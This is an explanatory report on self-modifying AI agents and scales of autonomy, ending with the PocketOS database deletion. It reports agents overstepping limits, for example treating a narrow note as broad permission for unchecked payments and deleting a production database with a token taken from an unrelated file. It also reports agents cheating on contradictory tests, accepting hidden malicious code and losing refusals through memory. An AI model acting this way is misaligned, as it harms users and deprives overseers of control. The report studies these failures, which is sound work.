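Cursor's engineers decide what their training loop rewards and can correct it. Shao and colleagues studied agents that update themselves with less supervision. They call it "misevolution" when an agent's changes to itself lead to unintended harm, and they looked for it in all four parts of the state.

The largest effect of memory came from an agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, an open model for programming. The agent did three rounds of ordinary software repairs from a standard benchmark and wrote down strategies it learned from them. The researchers then asked it for harmful code, with and without those strategies in its input. It refused 99.4% of the requests without them and 54.4% with them. The share of requests it fulfilled rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, and with the strategies it neither refused nor succeeded on the remaining quarter. The model's weights did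 not change. The researchers ran this test on only one model.

Researchers gave seven leading models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 40 short histories of earlier jobs in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each history included the feedback the agent had supposedly received and was followed by a new request. In more than 60% of cases, leading models repeated the kind of action that had scored well before, at the expense of the user or the company. Without the histories, none of the models did so. In one medical case, an agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. The researchers wrote the histories by hand to look for this failure, so 60% is not an estimate of how often it happens in normal use.

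A longer simulation tested whether an agent could pick up such a habit from its own experience. An agent using Qwen2.5-72B handled 100 rounds of customer service, and its behaviour on test requests stayed stable for the first 50. It then gave a refund in response to an unreasonable request and received a high rating. By round 60 it was treating refunds as a way to get good ratings and its safety had collapsed, so a single misleading success can apparently be enough to start the habit.

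Models that trained themselves on tasks they invented became steadily less safe, even when the tasks contained nothing harmful. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) found the same pattern with two training methods and models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. Over 500 training steps, refusal rates fell from 96–99% to about 70–75%, mostly in the first 200 steps.

To test how safely agents create and reuse tools, Shao and colleagues gave them a harmless job, such as unpacking an archive, for which they might write and save a small program. They then gave the agents a similar job with a trap, such as an archive built to write files where it shouldn't. Across eight models, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. In some cases the saved program was faulty, and in others the agent used a sound program without a necessary check. When the researchers offered agents useful-looking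 code with malicious parts hidden in it, the most careful model refused only 7.28% of the time.

The workflow experiment is the oddest of the four because the finished workflow looked harmless. An automatic procedure rearranged an agent's steps to improve its coding results, and the resulting workflow had the agent write three answers and combine them. For harmful requests, the combining step could favour the most detailed answer, which was also the most dangerous. Refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%.

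### Results on newer models

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) repeated the tests with hand-written histories and with tools on 11 newer models. It did not repeat the test in which refusals fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. With the histories, GPT-5.2's unsafe responses rose from 40% to 100% in sales, from 0% to 100% in customer service, and from 10% to 62.5% on average across the four fields. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe responses with or without the histories. The other ten models all gave unsafe responses in at least 40% of the sales cases even without a history, so memory explains only part of their sales results. Each field had only about ten cases.

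Newer models still accepted hidden malicious code in 82 to 95% of cases. A written warning to treat downloaded code as potentially unsafe cut the rate to 2.7% for Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but left it at 89% for Seed-OSS-36B. In the 2025 experiments, a similar warning had raised refusals to at most 69%, so the best models seem to have become better at following such a warning, though they are not much better at spotting the danger without one.

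Memories of harmless tasks make an agent less likely to refuse harmful requests. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that such memories raised the rate at which GPT-4o carried out harmful requests in a web browser from 37% to 51%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate from 17% to 22%. Because longer inputs can distract a model, the researchers also tried replacing the memories with extra instructions of the same length. The rates were then 38% and 17%, so the increase came from the content of the memories rather than their length. Zhao and colleagues think the memories push the agent towards acting because they consist almost entirely of ways to get things done. Adding memories of refusals made agents safer, but also made them refuse more harmless requests.

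*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on recent models. The researchers tested five Claude models, from Sonnet 4.6 to Fable 5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. In one experiment, an agent did a small chore, such as deleting an old to-do file, and the user told it to stop asking for confirmation. The agent saved a note. The researchers then started a new session with a simulated task that had much higher stakes, such as a $1.2 million payment run. When they had no notes, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 almost never acted without a necessary check. With notes, Sonnet 4.6 did so in 66 to 81% of cases and Opus 4.7 in 35 to 58%, depending on the kind of task.

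Much of the problem arose when the agents wrote the notes. In one, an agent wrote that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions", without mentioning the chore. Of 599 such notes, 93% gave broader permission than the user had given. Better notes would solve only part of the problem, because unsafe actions still rose to between 10 and 60% when the researchers gave agents the full transcript of the earlier session. An agent can therefore also go wrong by applying an accurate record to a situation it does not fit.

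The same study links memory to reward hacking. Agents spent ten sessions updating outdated tests and kept notes on how they did it. They then attempted programming tasks whose tests contradicted the specification, so they could pass only by cheating. Opus 4.8's cheating rate rose from 29% without notes to 74% with them, while the rate for Fable 5, the strongest model tested, rose only from 18% to 19%. But memory affected Fable 5 in other ways. After saving notes about users whom uncritical feedback had hurt, it claimed to find flaws in 54% of sound arguments, compared with at most 4% without notes.

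### Models that edit their own weights

In these experiments, either the weights stayed fixed or an ordinary training program changed them. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) had models choose the changes themselves. They gave Qwen3.5 models of four sizes access to their own weights and their graded answers to practice math problems. In each session, a model could write short programs to read and alter its weights, and could compare its answers to the same problems before and after an edit. The researchers blocked the usual training methods, so every new value came from the model's own reasoning.

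The largest model, with 27 billion weights, had eight sessions under the main procedure. It withdrew its edits in five and submitted an edit in three. The best edit added 0.5 to one setting in every layer of a certain type, which raised the model's accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The edited model also ran out of space less often before finishing an answer, so part of the gain probably comes from completing solutions it could already find. Each session started from the original weights, so the model was not building on its earlier improvements.

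Smaller models did badly. The 9-billion-weight model submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. The 4-billion-weight model's edits also left it unable to solve anything in its own tests, though it later withdrew them, and the smallest model made no edit. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale, which is plausible, but four sizes from one model family are weak evidence for a general rule.

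In another test, the researchers overwrote eight rows of one weight matrix in a copy of the largest model, and the copy then solved nothing. The undamaged model found the faulty matrix and raised the copy's accuracy to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the original. Its change to that matrix alone would have restored accuracy to 55.0%, but the model also altered 19 healthy matrices, which lowered the copy's accuracy.

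These were laboratory sessions, and no company is known to offer a product that works this way. If one did, improving mathematics scores would be weak evidence that the edits were safe, because self-trained models have become more willing to follow harmful instructions while training on harmless tasks.

### An adaptive controller in 1967

Machines that adjust themselves in use are much older than language models. The X-15 was an American rocket plane that flew to the edge of space, and the third one built had an adaptive flight controller called the MH-96. A flight controller moves the aircraft's control surfaces, and its gain determines how strongly it responds. The gain needs to be high in thin air, where the surfaces have little effect, but the same gain in dense air would make the aircraft swing violently. The MH-96 raised its gain until it detected a slight oscillation and then lowered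 it, so it could adjust to changing conditions without a table of preset values.

On 15 November 1967, Michael Adams flew this aircraft to a height of about 81 kilometres. An electrical disturbance had interfered with the controls, the plane drifted off its heading, and Adams appears to have misread an instrument. The plane went into a spin at about five times the speed of sound, then came out of it into a steep dive. The controller had begun to oscillate, which kept it from lowering its gain as the air grew denser. The plane pitched up and down with increasing force until it broke apart, killing Adams. Investigators attributed the loss of control mainly to distraction, the misread instrument and possibly vertigo, so the adaptive controller was only one of several causes.

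The same movement of the pilot's stick could move the control surfaces differently at different times, so the MH-96 meets at least the second half of the Commission's description. It also failed in a familiar way, because its rule for adapting worked in most flights but did the wrong thing in conditions its designers had not prepared for. Neither adaptation nor deaths in which it played a part are new, but more of a system can now adapt, and the changes can last longer. The MH-96 adjusted a few gains within a known range and kept nothing from one flight to the next, whereas an agent's notes can contain any instruction that can be written in a sentence and may still affect its behaviour months later.

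### What change does to testing and repair

Test results for one version of a system may not hold for the next. Supporting a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 tests without a failure. At 33 new versions a week, repeating those tests for each version would take 99,000 tests a week. In practice, successive versions are very similar, so most of the old evidence probably still applies, but engineers can't be sure which part does.

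Small changes can also add up. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates this with a hypothetical coding assistant that learns from its users' satisfaction. When it refuses to help with a security exploit, some users reply that they are security professionals, and many of them are telling the truth. Over thousands of conversations, the assistant learns to give in when people push back. An update that lowers its refusal rate by 0.1 percentage points is too small a change for a test with 1,000 requests to detect reliably, but 33 such updates a week would lower the rate by more than 40 points in three months. A team that compared each version only with the previous one could miss the decline, while a team that compared it with the version originally approved would notice within weeks. The initiative proposes that a system be re-evaluated when it drifts too far from its tested state.

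Faults also become harder to reproduce. At Tyler, the physicist and the operator could repeat the same keystrokes on the same machine until the malfunction returned. To repeat an agent's mistake, engineers need its weights, notes, tools and workflow exactly as they were when it happened. If the agent has since rewritten its notes, the same request may work. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who studies continual learning, told Transformer that with several learning systems running in parallel, "you don't really know who's making the mistakes". Saving a copy of the state before each important action would help a great deal. Copies of notes and small programs take little storage, but saving them means keeping more of users' private information.

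### Staged release, rollback and change control plans

Releasing a new version to a few users first, as CrowdStrike now does, takes longer than a five-hour cycle allows. Suppose a service gets a million requests a day and a new version fails badly once in 10,000 requests. If the company sends 1% of requests to the new version for five hours, that version will handle about 2,100 requests, and the chance of seeing at least one bad failure is about 19%. After a week it will have handled 70,000 requests and failed about seven times. Companies that update quickly have to rely more on tests before release, or accept that they may release several more versions before anyone notices a rare fault.

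Rolling back a model's weights to an earlier version is simple if the company has kept the old file. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had become too flattering. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward, and its tests before release had not led it to hold the update back.

Memory is harder to roll back because an agent may have copied a bad note into a summary, used the summary to write a tool, and shared the tool with other agents. Chen and colleagues point out that one success proves that an attack works, but proving a recovery requires checking every place where the bad influence could reappear. They found little research on whether repairs reach such copies or whether the problem returns once the agent starts learning again.

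It is therefore better to keep bad material out of memory in the first place. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied this with skills, which are written procedures that agents save and reuse. They gave agents a mixture of malicious and harmless tasks, then started a new session with only harmless tasks. In 15 of 21 combinations of agent and learning method, harm carried over into the new session. For example, an agent might save a routine for setting up a project that also sends private settings to an outside address, and later follow it for someone who asked only for the standard setup. Checking each skill when the agent saved it and again when the agent retrieved it cut harmful outcomes in one agent's new sessions from 21.3% to 4.0%, but also removed some steps that later tasks needed. All the agents ran on the same model, MiniMax-M2.7, so the figures may differ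 for other models.

Under a law that Congress passed in December 2022, a medical device manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve certain future changes along with the device itself. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes and how it will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. For instance, the maker of a program that looks for strokes on brain scans might get permission to retrain it on images from new scanners, provided that the retrained program still finds a stated share of strokes in a fixed set of test cases. The FDA's guidance, finalised in December 2024, allows for changes that a device makes automatically as well as those that engineers make by hand.

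Such plans suit narrow tools because the manufacturer can list the likely changes and state what counts as a pass. Nobody can list in advance every note a general agent might write, but a company could still limit what the agent may change without approval. It might let the agent record that a user likes short answers, but require a person to approve any note that removes a confirmation step. This would catch some of the notes that led agents to make unchecked payments, but not every dangerous note, since Liang and colleagues found that the breadth of a note did not consistently predict how often an agent went on to act unsafely.

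## Levels of autonomy and what they measure

Autonomy is the degree to which a system acts without human involvement. It is easy to confuse with capability (what a system is able to do), authority (what its permissions allow) and agency (choosing actions for their effects). For example, when a company makes an agent ask before it saves a note, the agent loses some autonomy but no capability. Researchers have published scales of autonomy since the 1970s, but these mix the four properties in different ways, so the same system can come near the top of one scale and near the bottom of another.

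### Autonomy, capability and authority

An employee may have full administrator access to a company's computers but, under company policy, do only a few everyday tasks. *Agent-initiated socio-technical reconfiguration* uses this example to separate what an agent's design makes possible from what its permissions allow and what it actually does. The article classifies agents by what their design makes possible, because nobody can guarantee that permissions and monitoring will keep a capable agent below that level. This is prudent for worst-case planning, but it groups an agent that has never changed its own configuration with one that rewrites it every night.

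Limits on an agent's authority also vary in strength. An agent told not to delete customer records can still do so, but one without the database password cannot.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. They imagine an agent whose only tool is a calculator, but which runs in the background all day and processes large numbers of calculations without supervision. This agent has high autonomy but little capability. Another agent might have many tools but stop regularly to ask for feedback, which makes it more capable and less autonomous.

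This definition of autonomy is based on how far an agent works without its user, and the user can be another AI agent. An agent that constantly consulted a second agent would therefore have low autonomy, even if no person was watching either of them. For safety, measuring human involvement is usually more useful.

An older meaning of "autonomy" also causes confusion. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) notes that many writers follow a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in which an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of what it perceives and learns. In that sense, a program that repeats the same steps every night has no autonomy, even if it has run for ten years without anyone checking it.

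### Agency

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a system is an agent if it would change how it acts if its actions affected the world differently. A rock blocking a pipe reduces the flow of water, but it is not an agent because it would not change if the pipe were wider. A company that sets its prices to maximise profit is an agent, because it would set different prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

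They illustrate the test with a mouse on a row of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

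and if it goes left, the chance is 0.30. If experimenters now put the cheese on the left nine times out of ten, the two chances swap. A mouse that learns of the change and starts going left has passed the test. It has to know about the change, for example from repeated trials, since no agent can adapt to something it has no way of detecting.

Kenton and colleagues do not count a thermostat alone as an agent, because it would not adapt if its actions had different effects. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would keep switching it on in a cold room and make the room colder. But the thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. They treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning the same way, because the training process adapts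 to what actions achieve, while the finished model, with its weights frozen, generally does not. The CoinRun agents that ran past the relocated coin similarly did not adapt to the change.

Language-model agents are harder to classify because they can adapt without any change to their weights. Suppose an agent reads in its instructions that the "archive" command now deletes files permanently. A capable agent will usually stop using that command to store files. If nobody mentions the change, it may keep archiving files until it notices that they have disappeared.

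Other definitions make agency and autonomy overlap. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) distinguishes agency from intelligence and measures it by how rigid a system's preferences are, how independently it operates and how persistently it pursues goals. Independent operation is close to what most scales call autonomy, so a regulator who limited both agency and autonomy could count independence twice. The test in *Discovering Agents* separates agency from autonomy because it does not depend on how closely anyone supervises the system.

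### Tool AI and agent AI

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used a similar distinction to criticise the Singularity Institute, a research group that worked on the dangers of very capable AI. The post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his argument. Google Maps plans routes much better than a person, but it displays a good route and leaves the driving to the user, rather than acting to maximise anything. Karnofsky called this kind of system a tool, as opposed to an agent, which would carry out the best action it found. According to *Tool AI*, an online reference entry, he agreed that a highly capable general agent would be dangerous, but thought developers could get most of the benefits without building one.

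The main objection is that people have strong reasons to turn useful tools into agents. Someone in a hurry to reach the airport may prefer a taxi to a map. In financial trading, a program that waits for a person to approve each order will lose to one that does not. Turning a tool into an agent is also easy, because the tool already does the difficult part, which is finding the action, and an ordinary program can carry it out. Developers began turning language models into agents in this way when they connected them to software tools.

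This objection is a good forecast of what companies will build, but the distinction is still useful. A person who reads a suggested route can notice that it crosses a flooded road, and a company can decide to keep that review step. Karnofsky's argument is weaker where it assumes that a system that only makes suggestions is not an agent. Cursor trains its Tab model on whether programmers accept its suggestions. If programmers' habits changed, the training would produce different suggestions, so the model and its training loop together pass the test in *Discovering Agents*. Together they select suggestions for their effect on the programmer, even though Tab never carries out an edit the programmer has not accepted.

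### From undersea vehicles to cars

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control underwater vehicles from a distance, especially vehicles with mechanical arms. Their scale of automation has ten levels, which later writers usually quote in a shortened form:

1. The person makes every decision and takes every action.
2. The computer lists the options.
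3. It narrows them down to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts.
7. It acts and then tells the person.
8. It acts and tells the person only if asked.
9. It acts and tells the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and acts without regard to the person.

Levels 2 to 4 concern who chooses the action. Levels 5 and 6 concern permission to carry it out, and levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person is told afterwards. A program that tidies a log file without telling anyone is therefore at a higher level than one that shuts down a pump and immediately reports it.

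*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides automated work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each one to a different degree. Google Maps gathers traffic data, analyses it and recommends a route, but leaves the driving to the user. A remotely controlled arm that copies an operator's hand movements carries out the action but leaves most of the other three functions to the operator. A single overall level would hide this difference. The paper also warns that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", since a person who used to do the work now has to monitor it.

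The scale with the most practical influence, from the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE), covers only cars and has six levels. At Level 0 the driver does everything. A Level 1 car has one automatic function to assist the driver, and a Level 2 car combines several, but the driver must stay engaged. At Level 3 the car does all the driving under certain conditions, and the driver must be ready to take over. A Level 4 car needs no driver under its stated conditions, and a Level 5 car needs none anywhere.

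The SAE levels measure how much of the driving a person is still responsible for, not how well a car drives or how far it can go. A shuttle that drives itself along one short route on a university campus is at Level 4, while a system that can steer on every motorway in a country is at Level 2 if the driver has to keep watching. Reading the levels as a ranking of ability would put these two systems in the wrong order. The scale works well as a guide to the driver's duties because it covers a single task and applies much the same test at each level.

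### The five user roles

Feng and colleagues define each level of autonomy for AI agents by what is left for the user to do. They describe five versions of one agent, all with the same model, tools and computer, and all asked for a report on how generative AI has affected the US economy.

| Level | User's role | How the agent and user produce the report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the work, and the agent suggests searches and summarises documents on request |
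| 2 | Collaborator | They divide up the work, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the user's views, and the user can request changes but not take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone and contacts the user only when it needs a password, is stuck or wants approval for an important step |
| 5 | Observer | The agent works alone, and the user can only read a log or switch it off |

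The same model could power any of these versions, which supports the claim that autonomy is a design decision. Feng and colleagues also propose that an independent body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. A certificate would lapse if the developer gave the agent a new tool or moved it to a new environment. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for companies to sort their own agents by risk, adopts the five roles and calls for stricter controls at higher levels.

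The proposed method for measuring an agent's level is less convincing. A tester would first run the agent on a set of tasks without help, and rate it at Level 5 if it succeeded often enough. If it failed, the tester would add approvals, then advice, and so on until it reached the required success rate. This measures how much help the agent needs to succeed, which depends heavily on its capability. A poor agent that never asks for anything would get a low rating, even though it is designed to work alone and will do so, with poor results, when a customer installs it.

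Feng and colleagues recognise that neighbouring levels can carry nearly the same risk. An agent that earns money by itself is little more dangerous than one that needs approval first, if the user only has to click once to approve. They also worry that users who have lost interest will approve requests without reading them, and that an agent may fail to identify which of its actions are important enough to need approval.

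### Agentic profiles

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate AI systems on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, the last of which separates a driverless car from a chatbot. Nature published their framework in August 2026 as *Agentic profiles for effective AI governance*, but the ratings below come from the 2025 version.

The autonomy levels adapt the SAE scale for driving automation to other systems. They run from 0, for a system that can act only as its controller dictates, to 5, for one that needs no oversight. At level 3, a system does most tasks by itself but relies on a person for critical decisions. Goal complexity ranges from a single aim that a system can pursue directly to goals that it has to break into many parts and balance against each other.

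Efficacy is an agent's power to change the world, based on how much it can change and the kind of environment in which it acts. An agent that can only observe is at level 0 in any environment. An agent with a limited set of actions is at level 1 in a simulation, level 2 if it affects the world only through people, and level 3 if it acts on physical objects. With near-complete control of its surroundings, it would be at levels 3, 4 and 5 in those three environments, respectively.

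| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude with tools have the same autonomy rating, but AlphaGo can affect only a game of Go, while Claude can change files on someone's computer. This difference is a strong reason to report several numbers rather than autonomy alone. A chatbot's ratings can also change considerably when a developer gives it tools, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that its profile has to be redrawn when that happens.

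The efficacy scale has no category for the environment where coding agents work. Its three environments are simulated, physical and "mediated", where a system affects the world through people. An agent that deletes a company's database fits none of these, because it changes a real system without moving a physical object or needing a person to act on its advice. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put Claude mainly in the mediated category but note that it can also act more directly. That was reasonable for a model from 2024, but it fits less well now that agents do much of their work by running commands.

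### The same systems on three scales

Comparing several familiar systems makes the disagreements easier to see. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated a chatbot and a driverless taxi themselves. The other ratings are based on the wording of each scale, and a reasonable person could move several of them by a level.

| System | Ten-level scale (1–10) | User roles (1–5) | Agentic profile, autonomy only (0–5) |
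|---|---|---|---|
| Script that deletes old files every night | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Aircraft autopilot holding a set course | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Driverless taxi | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Chatbot | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Coding agent that asks before every action | 5 | 1 or 2 | 2 |
| The same coding agent without approval prompts | 7 | 4 | 3 |

The script, the most striking case, gets the highest rating for user roles because nobody is involved while it runs, and almost the lowest in the agentic profile because it does one fixed task. Feng and colleagues wrote their levels for systems that contain an AI model, so strictly speaking the script is outside their scale, but it differs little from their agent with a calculator. Both ratings are defensible, since the user-role rating describes how closely people supervise the script and the agentic profile describes how much it can do without them.

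The autopilot's level of autonomy depends on which decisions a scale includes. It moves the control surfaces many times a minute without the pilot's approval, so it is at level 7 for those movements. The pilot chooses the course and altitude, so the pilot is an operator in Feng and colleagues' terms. The SAE scale does not cover aircraft, but a similar car would be at Level 2 because its driver would have to keep watching, as the pilot does. The taxi is at Level 4 on that scale.

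Removing the coding agent's approval prompts raises its level on all three scales without changing its capability. The label "approver" for Level 4 of the user roles is confusing, because a Level 4 agent asks for approval only occasionally. An agent that asks before every action ranks much lower, even though its user spends far more time approving things.

Approval also covers only part of the work. When a coding agent requests permission to delete a folder, the user sees the command, but the agent has already decided which files to read and concluded that nobody needs the folder. In the terms of Parasuraman and colleagues, the agent gathers the information, analyzes it and chooses the action on its own, and only carrying out the action requires approval. A user who has not looked at the folder has little basis for refusing.

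Autonomy scales can use the same word for different things. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets the five user roles from Feng and colleagues beside the autonomy levels in Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*. Both scales have a "consultant" and a "collaborator". In the Google DeepMind scale, the consultant is the AI, which gives advice when a person asks for it, at level 2. In the scale by Feng and colleagues, the consultant is the user, whom the agent asks for advice, at level 3. "Collaborator" is level 3 in the Google DeepMind scale and level 2 in the other. A contract that required "level 3 autonomy or below" would be ambiguous unless it named the scale.

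None of these scales measures how many agents one person supervises. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* treats this as a separate axis for coding agents. At the low end, a person runs one agent. At the high end, a controlling program works through a list of jobs continuously and calls for a person only when something fails. Suppose every agent has the same level of autonomy and asks for approval once every ten minutes. Someone with one agent has plenty of time to read each request, but someone with twenty gets a request every 30 seconds on average.

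After its study *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended that the department "abandon efforts to define levels of autonomy" and develop a reference framework instead. That goes too far for cars, where drivers can learn from a single number whether they have to watch the road. The advice makes more sense for general agents. Someone deciding whether to give an agent access to a company's systems needs to know what it can change, which actions require approval and who will see the requests, and no single level contains all of that.

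### How much autonomy people grant

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the most detailed public figures on how people use agents. It covers Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool) by systems that customers built on Claude. For Claude Code, Anthropic measured how long each turn lasted, from when the agent started work until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted.

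The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It fell somewhat after mid-January. Anthropic suggests that this was partly because the number of users doubled by mid-February, and partly because people came back from their holidays to more tightly defined work.

The long turns lengthened steadily and did not jump when Anthropic released a new model. The company infers that the models could already have handled more autonomy than people were giving them. It compares the figures with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours about half the time. Anthropic notes that the two are not directly comparable, because METR measured how long a person would need and Anthropic measured how long the agent ran. A simpler explanation for the gap is that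 users have good reason to supervise an agent that fails at half of all five-hour tasks.

People gave Claude Code more freedom as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so part of the increase may come from people who wanted to give it more independence from the start but took time to change the settings. Feng and colleagues describe autonomy as the developer's decision, but here the developer set a default and many users overrode it. Anthropic therefore treats autonomy as something the model, the user and the product produce together.

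Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had completed around 10 sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action in advance and seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the figures do not measure how closely users were watching. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%), but another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much.

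The agent also limited its own autonomy by asking questions. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. About 35% of its stops were to offer a choice between approaches, and 11% were to get approval or confirmation. A question is useful only if it comes at the right moment, and these counts don't measure timing. Cursor's Composer, for example, learned to ask questions to avoid risky edits.

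Later figures are scarce. Anthropic's follow-up study of Claude Code, with data up to April 2026, found average use of 20 hours a week, which suggests that many more people have now reached the point where they stop approving each action. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* combines separate records from Claude Code with GitHub data on code changes. It sorts agents by turn length and human involvement, without defining autonomy. Turn length is easy to record, but a faster model doing the same work will have shorter turns and appear less autonomous.

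Outside Claude Code, Anthropic could see individual tool calls but not whole sessions. It estimated that 80% of these calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that 73% had a person involved in some way. A person was involved in 67% of calls for complex work, compared with 87% for the simplest tasks. Claude classified the calls, and checks showed that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true shares of calls with a person involved are probably lower. But customers may have had staff review the results later, which Anthropic could not see.

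Only 0.8% of the actions in the sample, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an e-mail to a customer. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of all the tool calls, and programmers can usually restore an earlier version of their code, so the share could be higher in other kinds of work. Some of the riskiest actions were probably tests or simulations, which would make the figure too high. If each action independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, an agent that took 100 actions would have a 55% chance of taking at least one irreversible action. In practice, these actions are concentrated in certain tasks. An agent that answers customers' e-mails takes one with every reply, while an agent that edits a saved copy of a program may take none all day.

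## Failures when people supervise little

Giving an agent more autonomy leaves people fewer chances to stop its mistakes, though it does not in itself cause more of them. If a coding agent misreads a file name, a user who approves every command may notice before the agent deletes the wrong file, while a user who has turned approvals off will find out only afterward. Supervision can also fail when someone is nominally in charge, because the damage happens too quickly, small errors build up over a long task, the supervisor loses attention or skill, or nobody checks an agent's report that it has finished.

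### Damage faster than a person can react

When a failure continues until someone stops it, the harm is roughly

harm = rate of harm × (time to notice + time to understand + time to stop).

Faster software raises the rate of loss, but the three times depend mostly on people. Knight Capital lost about $10 million a minute while its staff tried to work out where the trades were coming from. Shortening any of these times reduces the total loss, so it helps to have an off switch that people can find quickly.

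An off switch can't stop a single harmful action that is over before anyone can reach the switch. Protection has to come from requiring approval or restricting the action beforehand, or from being able to undo it afterwards. PocketOS, a small software company, seemed to have neither kind of protection when an AI agent deleted its main database.

### The PocketOS deletion

Car rental firms use PocketOS's software to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live one that customers rely on. The agent was running in the Cursor editor on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took nine seconds. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, an employee of the hosting company, Railway, gave its side in *Your AI wants to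 nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, where developers test changes before customers see them. It found a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway. This required an access token, which works like a password for programs. The agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send one command to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway instructions, and Railway's system deleted the volume. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and the API did not require confirmation.

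The volume held both the production data and the backups that PocketOS knew about. The most recent other copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental firms no longer had any record of the people arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and e-mails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

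Railway was in fact able to recover the data. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site, and that the agent's command had made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026) quotes Crane saying that Railway's chief executive got the data restored within 30 minutes. Those 30 minutes began when the two men made contact on Sunday, so PocketOS had been without its recent data for about two days. The 6abc report calls Sunday the day after the incident, but Crane's own post, written on Saturday, places the deletion on Friday.

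### What the model did and what the permissions allowed

Both the model's behaviour and the systems around it contributed to the deletion.

| Stage | What the agent did | What the surrounding systems allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Credential problem | Chose to delete a volume without asking | The agent could send commands without a person's approval |
| Search for a token | Took one from an unrelated file | The token gave access to the whole Railway account |
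| Deletion | Assumed that the volume belonged only to staging | The API deleted it immediately, with no confirmation or undo |
| Backups | Did not first read how Railway stores them | The same command removed them from the customer's view |

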